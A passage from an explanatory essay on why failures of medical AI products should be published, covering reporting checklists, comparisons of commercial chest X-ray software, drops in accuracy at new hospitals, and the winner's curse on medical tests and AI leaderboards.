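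CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, had 42 items when it came out in 2020 and has had 44 since an update in 2024.

### How well papers comply

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined earlier reviews that had scored imaging papers against the 2020 version of the checklist. Across 421 papers with item-by-item scores, the median paper reported 68% of the items that applied to it, and one in ten reported less than half.

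More than half of the papers left out 11 particular items. They include the following:

- the intended sample size and how the team arrived at it
- measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals
- a diagram of which patients the team included and excluded
- patients' demographic and clinical characteristics
- the handling of missing data
- an analysis of wrongly classified cases
- a registration number, and where to find the full protocol

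A reader needs roughly these details to interpret a failure. Without a planned sample size or a confidence interval, a bad score could be inconclusive, and without an error analysis, nobody can tell whether the system failed at the job it was built for. The review didn't separate favourable papers from unfavourable ones, so it is unknown whether reports of failures include these details more often.

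Compliance was higher in papers published after CLAIM appeared than in earlier ones, but it did not rise measurably afterward. Papers in the most cited quarter of journals complied best. True compliance may be somewhat lower than these figures, because the reviewers counted partly reported items as reported. Scoring is also subjective. Several people scored the papers in 28 of the reviews, but only three of those reviews measured how well the scorers agreed.

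### VERSIO-AI and the ordinary chatbot test

In one common kind of study, researchers give an off-the-shelf chatbot a set of questions and report the score. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that no existing guideline applies to these studies, because they involve no prediction model and no randomised trial. They propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that can be used alone or alongside existing guidelines.

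Medicine already has some guidance on what these reports should contain. TRIPOD-LLM explicitly covers tests of an existing language model on a healthcare task, and STARD-AI could also apply to a chatbot that diagnoses patients. The gap in guidance is real in law, education and other fields, but in medicine it is narrower and concerns the details. TRIPOD-LLM has a general item on settings but doesn't mention reasoning mode or access to tools such as web search, either of which can change a model's score. In an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, only 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on.

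Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to require three core items from their 13-item checklist before sending a paper to reviewers. Authors would state the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and the "capability frame", the kind of AI their conclusion is about, which has to match the model they tested. A team that tested a company's cheap model with reasoning off would have to say so and could not present the result as applying to the company's best model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting all three items takes about two sentences. The checklist is still a proposal, open to comment, and they expect to revise the item on capability frames.

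### Should the report name the product?

The Michigan researchers left Epic out of their title but named it in the abstract, so a hospital that ran the model could find out that the warning applied to it. That is the main reason to name products. Another is that other researchers can't repeat a test of an unknown system.

The main argument for anonymity is that it helps researchers get access to software. A vendor may refuse to lend its product if a bad score will appear under its name, and some licences let the vendor control publication anyway. Researchers have compared eye-screening systems both with the names hidden and with the names published. An anonymous comparison can show how much products differ, but a hospital can't use it to find out whether its own product was the worst.

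Vendors can also complain that a bad result stays attached to a product's name after the product has improved, as the Epic case suggests. Giving the version number and test date answers most of that complaint, so anonymity seems justified only when the test could not happen otherwise. Gringras and Salahshoor name six good papers but no badly reported ones, because they blame the field's habits and not individual authors. That is reasonable for a study of a whole literature, but a software buyer needs to know which product failed.

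### Should the vendor see it first?

A vendor knows its own product and may spot a wrong setting or an unsuitable type of image that the researchers missed. Epic publicly raised its objections about tuning and thresholds in statements to journalists. If the paper had included them with the researchers' answers, readers could have weighed the two together.

Showing a vendor the draft risks delay and pressure. The vendor can keep asking for more analyses while it sells the product, and a hospital that depends on the vendor for support may soften its report. TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to declare their funding and conflicts of interest, but not whether a vendor saw a draft. A sensible compromise would be to send the vendor the methods and the misclassified cases, set a deadline of a few weeks, and publish its reply with the paper. The vendor could correct factual errors but not block publication.

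### Should researchers register the study?

Registering a study means filing its plan publicly before it starts. This makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing the scores, and it leaves a record if the team never publishes. Researchers can still change their plans. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their audit, then replaced the model they had planned to use for reading papers and dropped some analyses. Readers can see these changes because the plan was public.

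Registration works less well for stored scans. Researchers may have already looked at them, so a filing date proves little. Registration also takes time, and a hospital that has just tested software for its own purposes might decide that a paper isn't worth the trouble. The TRIPOD-LLM guideline requires a statement about the protocol and registration only for evaluations inside a clinical workflow, and authors can satisfy it by saying they had neither. A short dated plan with the threshold, minimum performance and sample size would bring most of the benefit with little effort, even if it were posted on a hospital's website.

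### The Declaration of Helsinki

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research, is stricter. Its 2024 revision requires researchers to publish negative and inconclusive results as well as positive ones, or otherwise make them public. It also requires them to register research on human participants before recruiting the first one. The Association adopted the declaration for doctors but wants everyone involved in medical research to uphold it, which would include a company's engineers. The declaration isn't law and has no means of enforcement of its own.

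The Declaration of Helsinki covers research on identifiable human data, so a hospital that tests software on scans linked to its patients' records has a duty to publish whatever it finds. If the scans are truly anonymous, the duty does not clearly apply. Removing patients' names may not make scans anonymous, because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a detailed head scan. The Declaration's rule on registration fits stored scans badly in any case, since nobody recruits the patients. A chatbot test on invented case descriptions involves no patients and falls outside the Declaration.

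## Is one good system all a buyer needs?

A hospital manager can agree that researchers ought to publish their failures and still see no reason to read them. The hospital wants software for one job, and some company sells software that does it. Spelled out, the buyer's argument has five premises:

1. The hospital has one task, such as finding lung cancer on chest X-rays.
2. At least one system on the market does that task well enough.
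3. The hospital can find out which one.
4. The system will work on the hospital's own patients.
5. It will go on working after the purchase.

If all five are true, the hospital can buy that system and ignore the rest of the market. Whether a rival product misses a tenth of cancers or nine tenths doesn't affect the hospital's patients. Many hospitals may soon face this choice, since the British government announced new spending on AI for the National Health Service (NHS) in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026).

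### What the argument gets right

One system that does a task shows that software can do it, however many other systems fail. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a multinational study in which AI-assisted reading of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays found 209 lung malignancies that doctors had not diagnosed. If fifty other products had missed all 209, a hospital should avoid those products, but their failures would give it no reason to doubt the one that worked.

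A buyer also needs only an adequate system, which is easier to find than the best one. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tested 20 general-purpose models on identifying which of 900 invented patients needed prompt attention. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, where 100 is perfect, but the test could not separate it from four other models. It also could not separate GPT-6 Astra, which cost $21.97 to run on all 900 cases, from GPT-6 Luna, which cost $0.46. A buyer who would be happy with either could choose on price. But scores on invented patients don't show that any of these models is fit for a clinic.

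The rest of the argument depends on facts about products and hospitals. Chest X-rays are a good case for checking those facts, because two research teams have each tested seven commercial products side by side.

### Two comparisons of chest X-ray software

Project AIR is a Dutch-led programme that tests radiology AI on sale in Europe. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection*, ran seven products on the chest X-rays of 386 patients from seven Dutch hospitals. A chest radiologist used CT scans to decide which patients had nodules, and 144 did. Seventeen human readers of varying experience read a random 140 of the X-rays. Four products beat the readers' average, and Oxipit, which makes one of them, lists their scores:

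| Product | AUC | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Insight CXR (Lunit) | 0.93 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Annalise Enterprise CXR (Annalise.ai) | 0.90 | 0.87–0.94 |
| ChestEye (Oxipit) | 0.88 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Milvue Suite (Milvue) | 0.86 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Average of 17 readers | 0.81 | 0.77–0.85 |

The products from Infervision, Siemens Healthineers and Vuno showed no clear difference in performance from the readers. On this evidence, adequate software exists and buyers know which companies sell it.

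The second comparison was less encouraging. Ahmed Maiter, who had led the Sheffield test of Samsung's software, and his colleagues ran seven products on 5,235 chest X-rays from the same hospital trust, one per patient. Family doctors had requested the X-rays between July 2020 and February 2021. Seventy-two patients (1.4%) had a confirmed lung cancer that was visible on the X-ray. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, and AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* report the range of results, which the table compares with the radiologists' original reports.

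| | Lowest product | Highest product | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% (15 of 72) | 77.8% (56 of 72) | 59.7% (43 of 72) |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% |

The lowest figures may not all belong to the same product. Three products caught more cancers than the radiologists did, and four caught fewer. All seven raised more false alarms than the radiologists, from 10 to 2,039 more.

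The products with the most false alarms did not catch the most cancers, even though lowering a product's threshold increases both. The lowest overall accuracy was 58.7%. Given the other ranges, the product with that score must have had a specificity of about 59% and caught fewer than 40 of the 72 cancers. It flagged about 2,100 patients without visible cancer and still missed more cancers than the radiologists did.

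The products also differed in which patients they flagged. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One X-ray, of an 86-year-old woman, had a Golden S sign, an S-shaped outline that strongly suggests a tumour. Three products found nothing on it. Another marked the right area but labelled it a collapsed segment of lung and did not indicate possible cancer.

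Samsung's software did not take part, but the results Maiter and colleagues reported for it fall within these ranges. It caught about two thirds of the visible cancers, with a specificity of about 83%. The product they judged unsuitable in 2023 would therefore probably have ranked somewhere in the middle of the field. A hospital that picked one of the seven at random would probably have bought a product that caught fewer cancers than its own radiologists. The existence of adequate software does little to help buyers who don't know which products are adequate.

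### Did the order hold?

Four vendors took part in both comparisons: Infervision, Milvue, Oxipit and Annalise.ai (now trading as Harrison.ai). If Project AIR had identified the good products, those products should have done well in Sheffield too.

Outsiders can't tell which product got which score. The Sheffield team published the names and versions of the products but, according to RT Medical, a Brazilian medical imaging site, did not link the scores to the vendors. Products from Harrison.ai, Milvue and Oxipit all beat the human readers in 2024. They could be the three that caught more cancers than the Sheffield radiologists, or all three could be among the four that caught fewer.

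Even with names attached, the check would have been rough. Project AIR's intervals for the three vendors overlap, so their order was already uncertain. The Dutch test measured detection of nodules, which 37% of its patients had, while the Sheffield test measured detection of visible cancers, which 1.4% of its patients had. Some of the products had also changed. An earlier comparison of four products on 2,040 patients, described in Diagnostic Imaging, used version 2.2 of Annalise's software and version 1.24 of Milvue's. By the Sheffield comparison these were at 3.8 and 2.1, while Oxipit's was still at 2.6.

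Lunit's product did best in the Dutch Project AIR but was not in the Sheffield test. A British hospital that wants to buy it therefore has to guess how well it would do on patients referred by family doctors, and how it compares with the best product in Sheffield, whose name is not public.

### Choosing without a score

Most buyers have less evidence than this. Project AIR tested nine products (seven for lung nodules and two for another task) out of 17 that were eligible, and Diagnostic Imaging reports that several vendors declined to take part. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* cites a review that found no scientific evidence on performance for two thirds of the AI products with a CE mark, which a product needs for sale in Europe.

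NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, found the same gap when it looked at 14 products for detecting suspected lung cancer on the chest X-rays of patients referred from primary care. NICE's *Committee discussion* records that 10 of the 14 had no relevant published evidence, including InferRead DR Chest and qXR, which the Sheffield team later tested. Buyers therefore could not tell whether most of these products were good or bad, because nobody had published relevant results, positive or negative.

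The evidence for AI that reads CT scans is similar. *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2026) describes a review of 16 CE-marked products. Only 6.7% of the supporting studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test before collecting the patients' data, and none measured the effect on patients' health.

A hospital should run its own test, but a local test reveals some faults better than others. If a hospital ran a product on 1,000 chest X-rays requested by family doctors, 14 patients would have a visible cancer at Sheffield's rate. If the product caught 8 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 33% to 79%, which includes the sensitivities of both a poor product and the best one in Sheffield. Even with all 72 of Sheffield's cancers, a sensitivity of 60% would have an interval from 48% to 70%.

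False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cancers, because nearly all of the patients are healthy. With 986 healthy patients, a specificity of 90% would have a margin of error of only about two points. So a small hospital can quickly reject a product that raises too many false alarms, but it needs other people's tests to learn how many cancers the product misses. Those tests help most if they cover every product on the market and all the results are published. If only the favourable results appear, the buyer will overrate the products. The top scorer in a small test has probably been lucky as well, an effect called the winner's curse.

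### Good for which job?

Whether a diagnostic system works well enough depends in practice on what the hospital does when the software flags a case, although the buyer's argument implies that it depends only on the software.

Some hospitals might send flagged patients for a CT scan without waiting for a radiologist. If every false alarm in Sheffield had led to a scan, the product with the fewest false alarms would have added about £1,200 in costs for the 5,235 patients, and the one with the most about £244,000. A missed cancer matters less here, as long as a radiologist still reads the X-rays the software did not flag. Maiter's team concluded that a hospital planning this should favour high specificity and a high positive predictive value.

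Other hospitals might use the software to order the reading list, so that radiologists see suspicious X-rays first. A false alarm then only moves a healthy patient up the queue, while a missed cancer goes to the back. The team recommended high sensitivity and a high negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who are healthy) for this use and for helping radiologists spot what they would otherwise overlook.

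Even a reading list can handle only so many false alarms. A product that raised some 2,100 of them among 5,235 patients would mark about four X-rays in ten as urgent, and the urgent X-rays would form a queue of their own. When disease is rare, negative predictive value is as easy to misread as overall accuracy. Every product in Sheffield scored at least 98.7%, barely more than a program that never flagged anyone would have scored.

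A system can also sort X-rays correctly and still not give the hospital what it wanted. In the LungIMPACT trial, Nick Woznitza and colleagues at five NHS trusts in England used version 4.0 of Qure.ai's qXR to move suspicious X-rays to the top of the list. They switched this on or off at random each day and compared 93,326 X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and to a lung cancer diagnosis 44 days with the software and 46 without, a difference well within chance. The software also created work. According to the Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, it disagreed with the radiologist on 30% of X-rays, and expert staff carried out 28,000 reviews of the discrepancies.

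This trial is relevant to a hospital considering a different vendor's product to reorder its reading list, because the failure probably stems from the hospital's pathway rather than the product. When patients wait a median of 53 days for a CT scan, reading the X-ray a little sooner may not help them, whichever company's software does the sorting. Woznitza and colleagues advised against using AI to reorder X-rays requested by family doctors, and suggested that hospitals pair the software with immediate human review and rapid follow-up tests.

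### Good for which patients?

Hospitals have to find lung cancer in several different groups of patients. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models*, tested eight models that estimate whether a lung nodule is cancerous. They used records collected between 2002 and 2021 from more than 4,000 patients, in nine groups from various hospitals. Some models were traditional statistical formulas and others were AI systems that analyse CT scans.

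No AI model was best in every group. Models that used a single scan did well on nodules found through cancer screening, but less well in the other groups. The better models for nodules that turned up on scans done for another reason used several scans over time or combined the scan with other clinical information. None of the models did particularly well on nodules that doctors had found suspicious enough to biopsy.

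A hospital that bought the model that did best on screening patients could be using the wrong tool in its emergency department, where chance findings are common. It would also lack an adequate tool for its biopsy patients, because none of these eight models worked well for them. *Cohort-Aware Agents for Individualized Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (2025) addresses this problem with software that picks a different model for each group of patients. To choose correctly, such software needs data on where each model does badly.

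The ranking of the seven products in Project AIR also changed with the type of nodule. For nodules that were very hard to see, Diagnostic Imaging reports that only Lunit's product (AUC 0.76) and Annalise's (0.70) beat the radiologists (0.65). The other five did worse, including Milvue's and Oxipit's, which had beaten the readers overall. For the smallest nodules, between 5 and 9 mm across, Siemens Healthineers' product came second with 0.89, although it had shown no clear advantage over the readers overall. These subgroups contain far fewer patients than the full test, so some of the variation is probably chance. Still, a hospital that mainly wants to catch small cancers early would draw up a different shortlist from one that goes by the overall scores.

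A hospital that wants one product to read chest X-rays for everything may also find that it is a good buy for some findings and a poor one for others. In the earlier comparison on 2,040 patients, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 61% for vague airspace disease (faint clouding of the lung) and from 9% to 94% for small amounts of air or fluid around the lung.

### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

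A product that passed a sound test at another hospital, on the right task and the right kind of patient, may still perform worse at the buyer's. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Several factors can cause this drop, alone or together.

Equipment is one factor that can change how well a system performs. A neural network learns patterns of brightness and texture, and X-ray machines from different makers process images differently. The same lung can therefore get different scores on different machines, while the alert threshold stays the same. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, judges of its mammography contest found that the performance of individual algorithms varied significantly with the maker of the imaging equipment and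 with the clinic. All the X-rays in the 2026 Sheffield comparison came from one radiography system, so even the best product there might do worse at a hospital with different machines.

Developers also often train only on cases with an unambiguous diagnosis and leave out images that are dark, blurry or at an odd angle. The trained system is then strongest on cases that doctors already find easy. Works in Progress describes a pneumonia detector that did poorly when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it. A hospital that sees patients early in their illness will have more of these cases than the training set did.

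*Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* (Wong, 2026) summarises a test of 16 models that predict lung cancer risk to decide whom to screen. All 16 underestimated the risk in non-Hispanic Black participants, and most underestimated it in non-Hispanic White participants. How well such a model works at a hospital depends on the local population.

Finally, a model can overfit, meaning it learns quirks of its training data that have nothing to do with disease. Developers can detect this by testing at other hospitals, but many don't. Among the 2024 radiology models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital. More than half of the studies in the review of CT products lacked multicentre data.

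In Moscow, Arzamasov tested five products that look for lung nodules on chest X-rays, using records from examinations between 2020 and 2022 (*Independent evaluation of the accuracy of 5 artificial intelligence software*). All five scored below the figures their vendors had declared, and the best had an AUC of 0.812, about the same as the average human reader in Project AIR. Local patients and machines may not explain the whole gap, since the vendors may have chosen favourable test sets or a looser reference standard. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, because either way the hospitals did not get the accuracy the vendors had declared.

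The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives a cleaner comparison because four American health systems ran the same software. Some needed much higher alert thresholds than others to catch the same share of cases. A site that needed a low threshold would have caught fewer cases, perhaps far fewer, if it had copied a high one from another site, even though the software was working as designed.

Hospitals also differ in how their staff use the software. In a 2004 trial described by Works in Progress, 20 breast screening specialists read mammograms with prompts from detection software, and a second group read the same films without it. The group with the software found barely half of the cancers, compared with 68% for the other group. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because readers took the lack of a prompt as reassurance. Maiter's team worries about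 the opposite error, that radiologists will hesitate to overrule a false alarm. Both errors depend on how a department works, so testing the software alone will not reveal them.

### What happens after the purchase

A purchase contract names a product, but the product's software changes. The Sheffield comparison used version 4.1 of qXR, while the LungIMPACT trial had used 4.0. For Rayscape's product, the Sheffield researchers list "multiple versions", so the software changed even within a single study.

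Updates are usually meant to be improvements, and the second version of Epic's sepsis model was a large one. But an update can cause more false alarms even when the model gets better. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold at 30 because that gave a specificity of 90%. The vendor retrains the model, and the new version ranks patients more accurately, so the vendor can truthfully report a higher AUC. But the new version also gives everybody slightly higher scores, so more patients without the condition now score above 30. If specificity falls to 80%, the hospital gets twice as many false alarms.

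The remedy is to keep a set of local cases with known outcomes and run every new version on them before switching. Project AIR was designed to do this on a larger scale. Its organisers keep the test X-rays confidential so that vendors can't train on them and the team can retest products later. In September 2024, *Lung nodule detection on X-ray* (Besouw, 2024) invited vendors from the first round to submit their updated versions, and new vendors to take part. Neither of the two chest X-ray comparisons tests an old and a new version of one product on the same patients, which is the evidence a hospital would most want when deciding whether to accept an update.

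Hospitals can also have the opposite problem, where a product stays the same while the conditions around it change. According to Works in Progress, a vendor in the United States needs new approval for a retrained radiology model, which slows improvements. Meanwhile the hospital may buy new X-ray machines or start serving a different population.

General-purpose models change fastest. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick held the top two places on an early version of the MedSafe-Dx board, and Cortico now lists them only as reference points for measuring progress. The board has changed too. Clinical advisers and an audit found that its answer key often disagreed with other medical references, and a literature review judged that about two thirds of the answers the board had penalised were safe. A buyer who had picked a model from the early version would have relied on a ranking that its makers later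 revised.

### When rivals' failures matter to the buyer

The buyer's argument is partly right. If a hospital has tested a system on enough of its own patients, with its own machines and staff, for the job it has in mind, and the system passed, the hospital can ignore bad results for other products until something changes. A new paper showing that six competitors fail would give it no reason to stop using its system.

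Few hospitals start out knowing which system is good, and published failures are most useful while they are still choosing. To identify a good system, a buyer has to rule out others, and a small hospital can't measure sensitivity well enough to do this alone. A published failure that names the product and version spares the hospital a test. This helps more when the products differ more. Project AIR also tested two programs that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. They were off by 0.63 and 0.57 years on average, against 0.68 for expert readers, so either would have been a reasonable choice. Among the chest X-ray products in Sheffield, the wrong choice could mean catching 15 cancers instead of 56.

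To judge whether a product will work at a new hospital, a buyer needs to know about that product's own failures. The buyer's argument justifies ignoring only the failures of rivals, but a manager who habitually skips negative papers will miss these as well. A product that did well in the Netherlands and badly in Moscow would still be a candidate, and the bad result would show the hospital what to look for in its own test. Cornelia Schaefer-Prokop and Steven Schalekamp, who both worked on Project AIR, wrote in an editorial on the Sheffield comparison that finding out why the tools differ is as important as knowing that they do. An average score doesn't explain the differences, so researchers have to publish which patients each product got wrong.

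## Why publish failures when a good system already exists?

A hospital that has tested its own system thoroughly can ignore the failures of competing systems. But most people who read that a system works have only someone else's score to judge by, and how strong that evidence is depends on how many other scores there were. A score of 86% from a company's only attempt is better evidence than the same score from the best of ten attempts.

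### The best of ten equal tools

Suppose ten companies each sell software for finding lung cancer, and every product catches exactly 80% of cancers. Researchers test each product on a different group of 100 patients with cancer, so the scores will vary by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or 4 percentage points.

The scores might come out as 86, 84, 83, 82, 80, 80, 78, 77, 76 and 74. Based on figures in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026), the best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, which puts it at about 86%. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

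The figure of 1.54 assumes that luck follows a bell curve. Viakhirev and colleagues also proved an upper limit that holds for independent errors with any distribution, which is 8.5 points here.

The ten scores average 80% and have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.8 points. Luck alone would produce about 4, so the winner is probably no better than the others. Readers need all ten scores to make this comparison. The company may report only its 86%, with a confidence interval of 79% to 93%, which would be right for a single test but doesn't account for the other nine.

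Ten scores can't prove that the products are equal, though. If their true sensitivities differed a little, the standard deviation might be 5 points instead of 4, and ten products are too few to reliably detect that difference.

Researchers can reduce the curse by running every product on the same patients. A faint tumour is hard for all of them to detect, so their scores rise and fall together. If half of the luck were common to all ten products, the best score would average about 84%. Pooling the ten groups of 100 patients helps even more. If every product read all 1,000 scans, the best score would average 82% at most. This design suits software because running one more product on a stored scan takes little work, while finding another confirmed cancer is hard.

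Viakhirev and colleagues tested eight set-ups of one language model on a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the best score overstated the best set-up's true accuracy by 3.1 points. When each answered eight questions of its own, the overstatement was 18.9 points.

### How the losing scores correct the winning one

Real products differ in quality. Suppose the ten true sensitivities average 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck still adds 4. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so the scores have a variance of 9 + 16 = 25. Real differences account for 9/25 of that, or 36%, and luck for the rest. The best estimate of a product's true sensitivity therefore keeps 36% of the distance between its score and the average:

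true sensitivity ≈ 80 + 0.36 × (86 − 80) ≈ 82

This estimate has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the product's true sensitivity is probably between 77% and 87%.

Correcting the winning score for luck requires the average of all the scores and how much they would vary without luck. A reader with the full set can estimate the average directly, and the variation by subtracting the variance due to luck from the total variance. The correction is impossible with the winning score alone.

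The same formula adjusts low scores upward. A product that scored 74% probably has a true sensitivity of about 78%. So a team that tests ten products and publishes only the worst result will also mislead readers, by making that product look worse than it is.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement, which it traces to the "optimizer's curse" that Smith and Winkler described in 2006. In this example, the winner's score would average 87.7% and its true sensitivity 82.8%, an overstatement of 4.9 points.

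Selection also distorts the result when there is only one product. Suppose a product is truly 4 points worse than radiologists and the test has a standard error of 4 points. The product will beat them in about one test in six. If the company publishes only those results, the published lead will average about 2 points.

Correcting for luck matters most when products perform similarly. In the Sheffield comparison of chest X-ray products, luck would typically move each sensitivity by 6 points or less, while the best and worst were 57 points apart. If the scores centred on the middle of that range, the correction would lower the best score by only about two points. The best product does outperform the worst, but its lead over the second best may be due to luck.

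Retesting the winning product on new patients would give a buyer a score without the luck that helped it win. But a typical hospital has too few cancer cases for a precise retest, so it has to rely on the losing products' scores to estimate how much luck may have raised the winner's.

### The winner's curse on AI leaderboards

Public leaderboards list the losing AI models as well as the winners, so researchers can use them to measure the winner's curse, the tendency of a top score to overstate the winner's true performance. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 14 benchmarks. They ranked the models on a random subset of each benchmark's tasks and compared the winner's score there with its score on the full set. They repeated this many times, averaged the excess and scaled it to the size of the full benchmark. The top scores were inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86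 points.

Two of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, tied for first place with 79.2%. Correcting for estimated inflation lowered that score to 78.3%. The change is small, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation. Thirteen entries were too close for the test to separate.

Medical tests often have far fewer than 500 ill patients, so the winning product's score may be inflated by more. Applying the same method to these tests would require a list of which patients each product got right, and few papers publish one.

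Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by votes from people who type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models there and published the score of only one, which let them hide the losing scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

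The team submitted two identical copies of one model, without telling the site, to show that luck could affect scores. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers asked the site to ban companies from withdrawing scores and to limit how many versions each could test privately.

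*The Leaderboard Illusion* had many authors from Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticised. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could test as many versions of a model as the site had room for, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. They also said that the paper's simulation, which suggested gains of 100 points or more, used an arbitrary amount of variation. They estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that new votes gradually remove the advantage.

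The size of the effect is therefore in dispute, and the simulation is weak evidence for it. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place but about 50 points for 20 in another. Both sides accept that picking the best of several scores inflates the result. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

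The software developer Simon Willison objected that the site keeps some scores private, so people can't use them to judge how good a company usually is at building models. New votes don't solve that problem. A medical vendor that tries 27 versions of its software on one hospital's scans and publishes only the best result creates the same problem, and no new votes come in to correct the published score.

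### When readers see mostly successes

*The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a paper on statistical significance, compares selective publication to bird-watching. If nobody publishes sightings of white swans, readers can't learn the usual colour of swans from reports of black ones.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, worked out how leaving negative results unpublished can mislead a field. In their model, researchers repeatedly test a claim, such as that a product detects a disease well enough. Journals publish every positive result but only some negative ones. Readers adjust their belief after each paper without allowing for the unpublished results, until they accept the claim as fact or reject it.

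In one of their examples, the claim is false but a test wrongly supports it 20% of the time, so 100 tests give 20 positive results and 80 negative ones. If journals publish every positive result but only one negative result in ten, readers see 20 positive papers and eight negative ones, so 71% of the papers support the claim. A true claim in the same example would get only 60% support if journals published everything, so readers will probably accept the false one. By the model's formulas, journals would have to publish about 40% of the negative results before belief moved, on average, in the right direction.

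Real readers know that some failures go unpublished, but rarely how many. In the model, true and false claims become easier to tell apart if journals publish negative results more readily as a claim nears acceptance. This suggests that a bad result for a product most hospitals trust deserves publication more than one for a product nobody trusts.

### Forty hospitals, seven products

Publishing failures also saves hospitals from repeating tests. If 40 hospitals each test seven products before choosing one, they run 280 tests. If researchers instead test each product once and publish all the results, each hospital only has to test its chosen product locally, for a total of 47 tests.

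The real saving would be smaller because few hospitals would test all seven. Suppose three of the products are good enough, and each hospital tries them in random order until it finds one. Each hospital would need two tests on average, so the 40 hospitals would run about 80 tests.

If one product works everywhere, publishing that single success saves as much work as publishing the failures too, since all 40 hospitals can go straight to it. But if it fails the local check at ten hospitals, each of them has six products left, two of which are good. Without published failures, each will need another 2.3 tests on average to find a good one, compared with probably one test if it has a full list of results.

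Pooling cases brings a larger gain in precision. One hospital's 14 or so cancers are too few to measure sensitivity well, but 40 hospitals together would have about 560, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within four points. Testing separately would cost more, and each hospital would learn less. Even with pooled results, each hospital would still need its local check.

Researchers who develop systems waste work in the same way. *Dealing with the positive publication bias* (Mlinarić, Horvat and Šupak Smolčić, 2017) points out that an idea that seems worth testing to one team will probably occur to another, which may then spend money testing it and get the same disappointing result.

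### What an explained failure is worth

Karl and colleagues, who want machine learning conferences to accept more negative results, also argue that an explained failure can lead to a better method. In 1994, researchers showed why recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, struggle to learn from steps far in the past. The long short-term memory network, published in 1997, was designed to address that weakness. Similarly, in medicine, the Epic Sepsis Model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor is a warning to anyone building a sepsis alarm.

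Karl and colleagues also argue that rewarding only improvements gives researchers bad incentives. A researcher who needs publications will avoid risky ideas and propose a new method instead of carefully retesting an old one. This can produce a large literature of little use. They cite a review that found 2,212 studies of AI for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers examined the 62 most promising and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

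They consider the objection that negative papers would lower the quality of research. They agree that the average paper reporting an improvement probably has more impact, and they don't want most papers to be negative. They want reviewers to judge a study's design as well as its score.

Another objection is that knowing a method fails in one setting is worth less than knowing it works in one. Karl and colleagues reply that careless testing also produces false successes, which is true but doesn't answer the point about value. The objection is reasonable for a new method that nobody uses, but much weaker for a medical product on sale, because hospitals need to know that the product fails regardless of what the failure implies about the method behind it.

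### The case for leaving some failures out

Some economists and statisticians have argued that journals should be selective. *Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Frankel and Kasy, 2022) makes the most careful version of this argument. In its model, the public already plans to do something, such as keep using a product, and a journal decides whether to publish a new study. Publishing has drawbacks, mainly that it takes attention from other studies, so the journal should publish only if the result would change the public's decision and the benefit of that change outweighs the drawbacks. Without those drawbacks, Frankel and Kasy would want journals to publish everything, ideally including the raw data.

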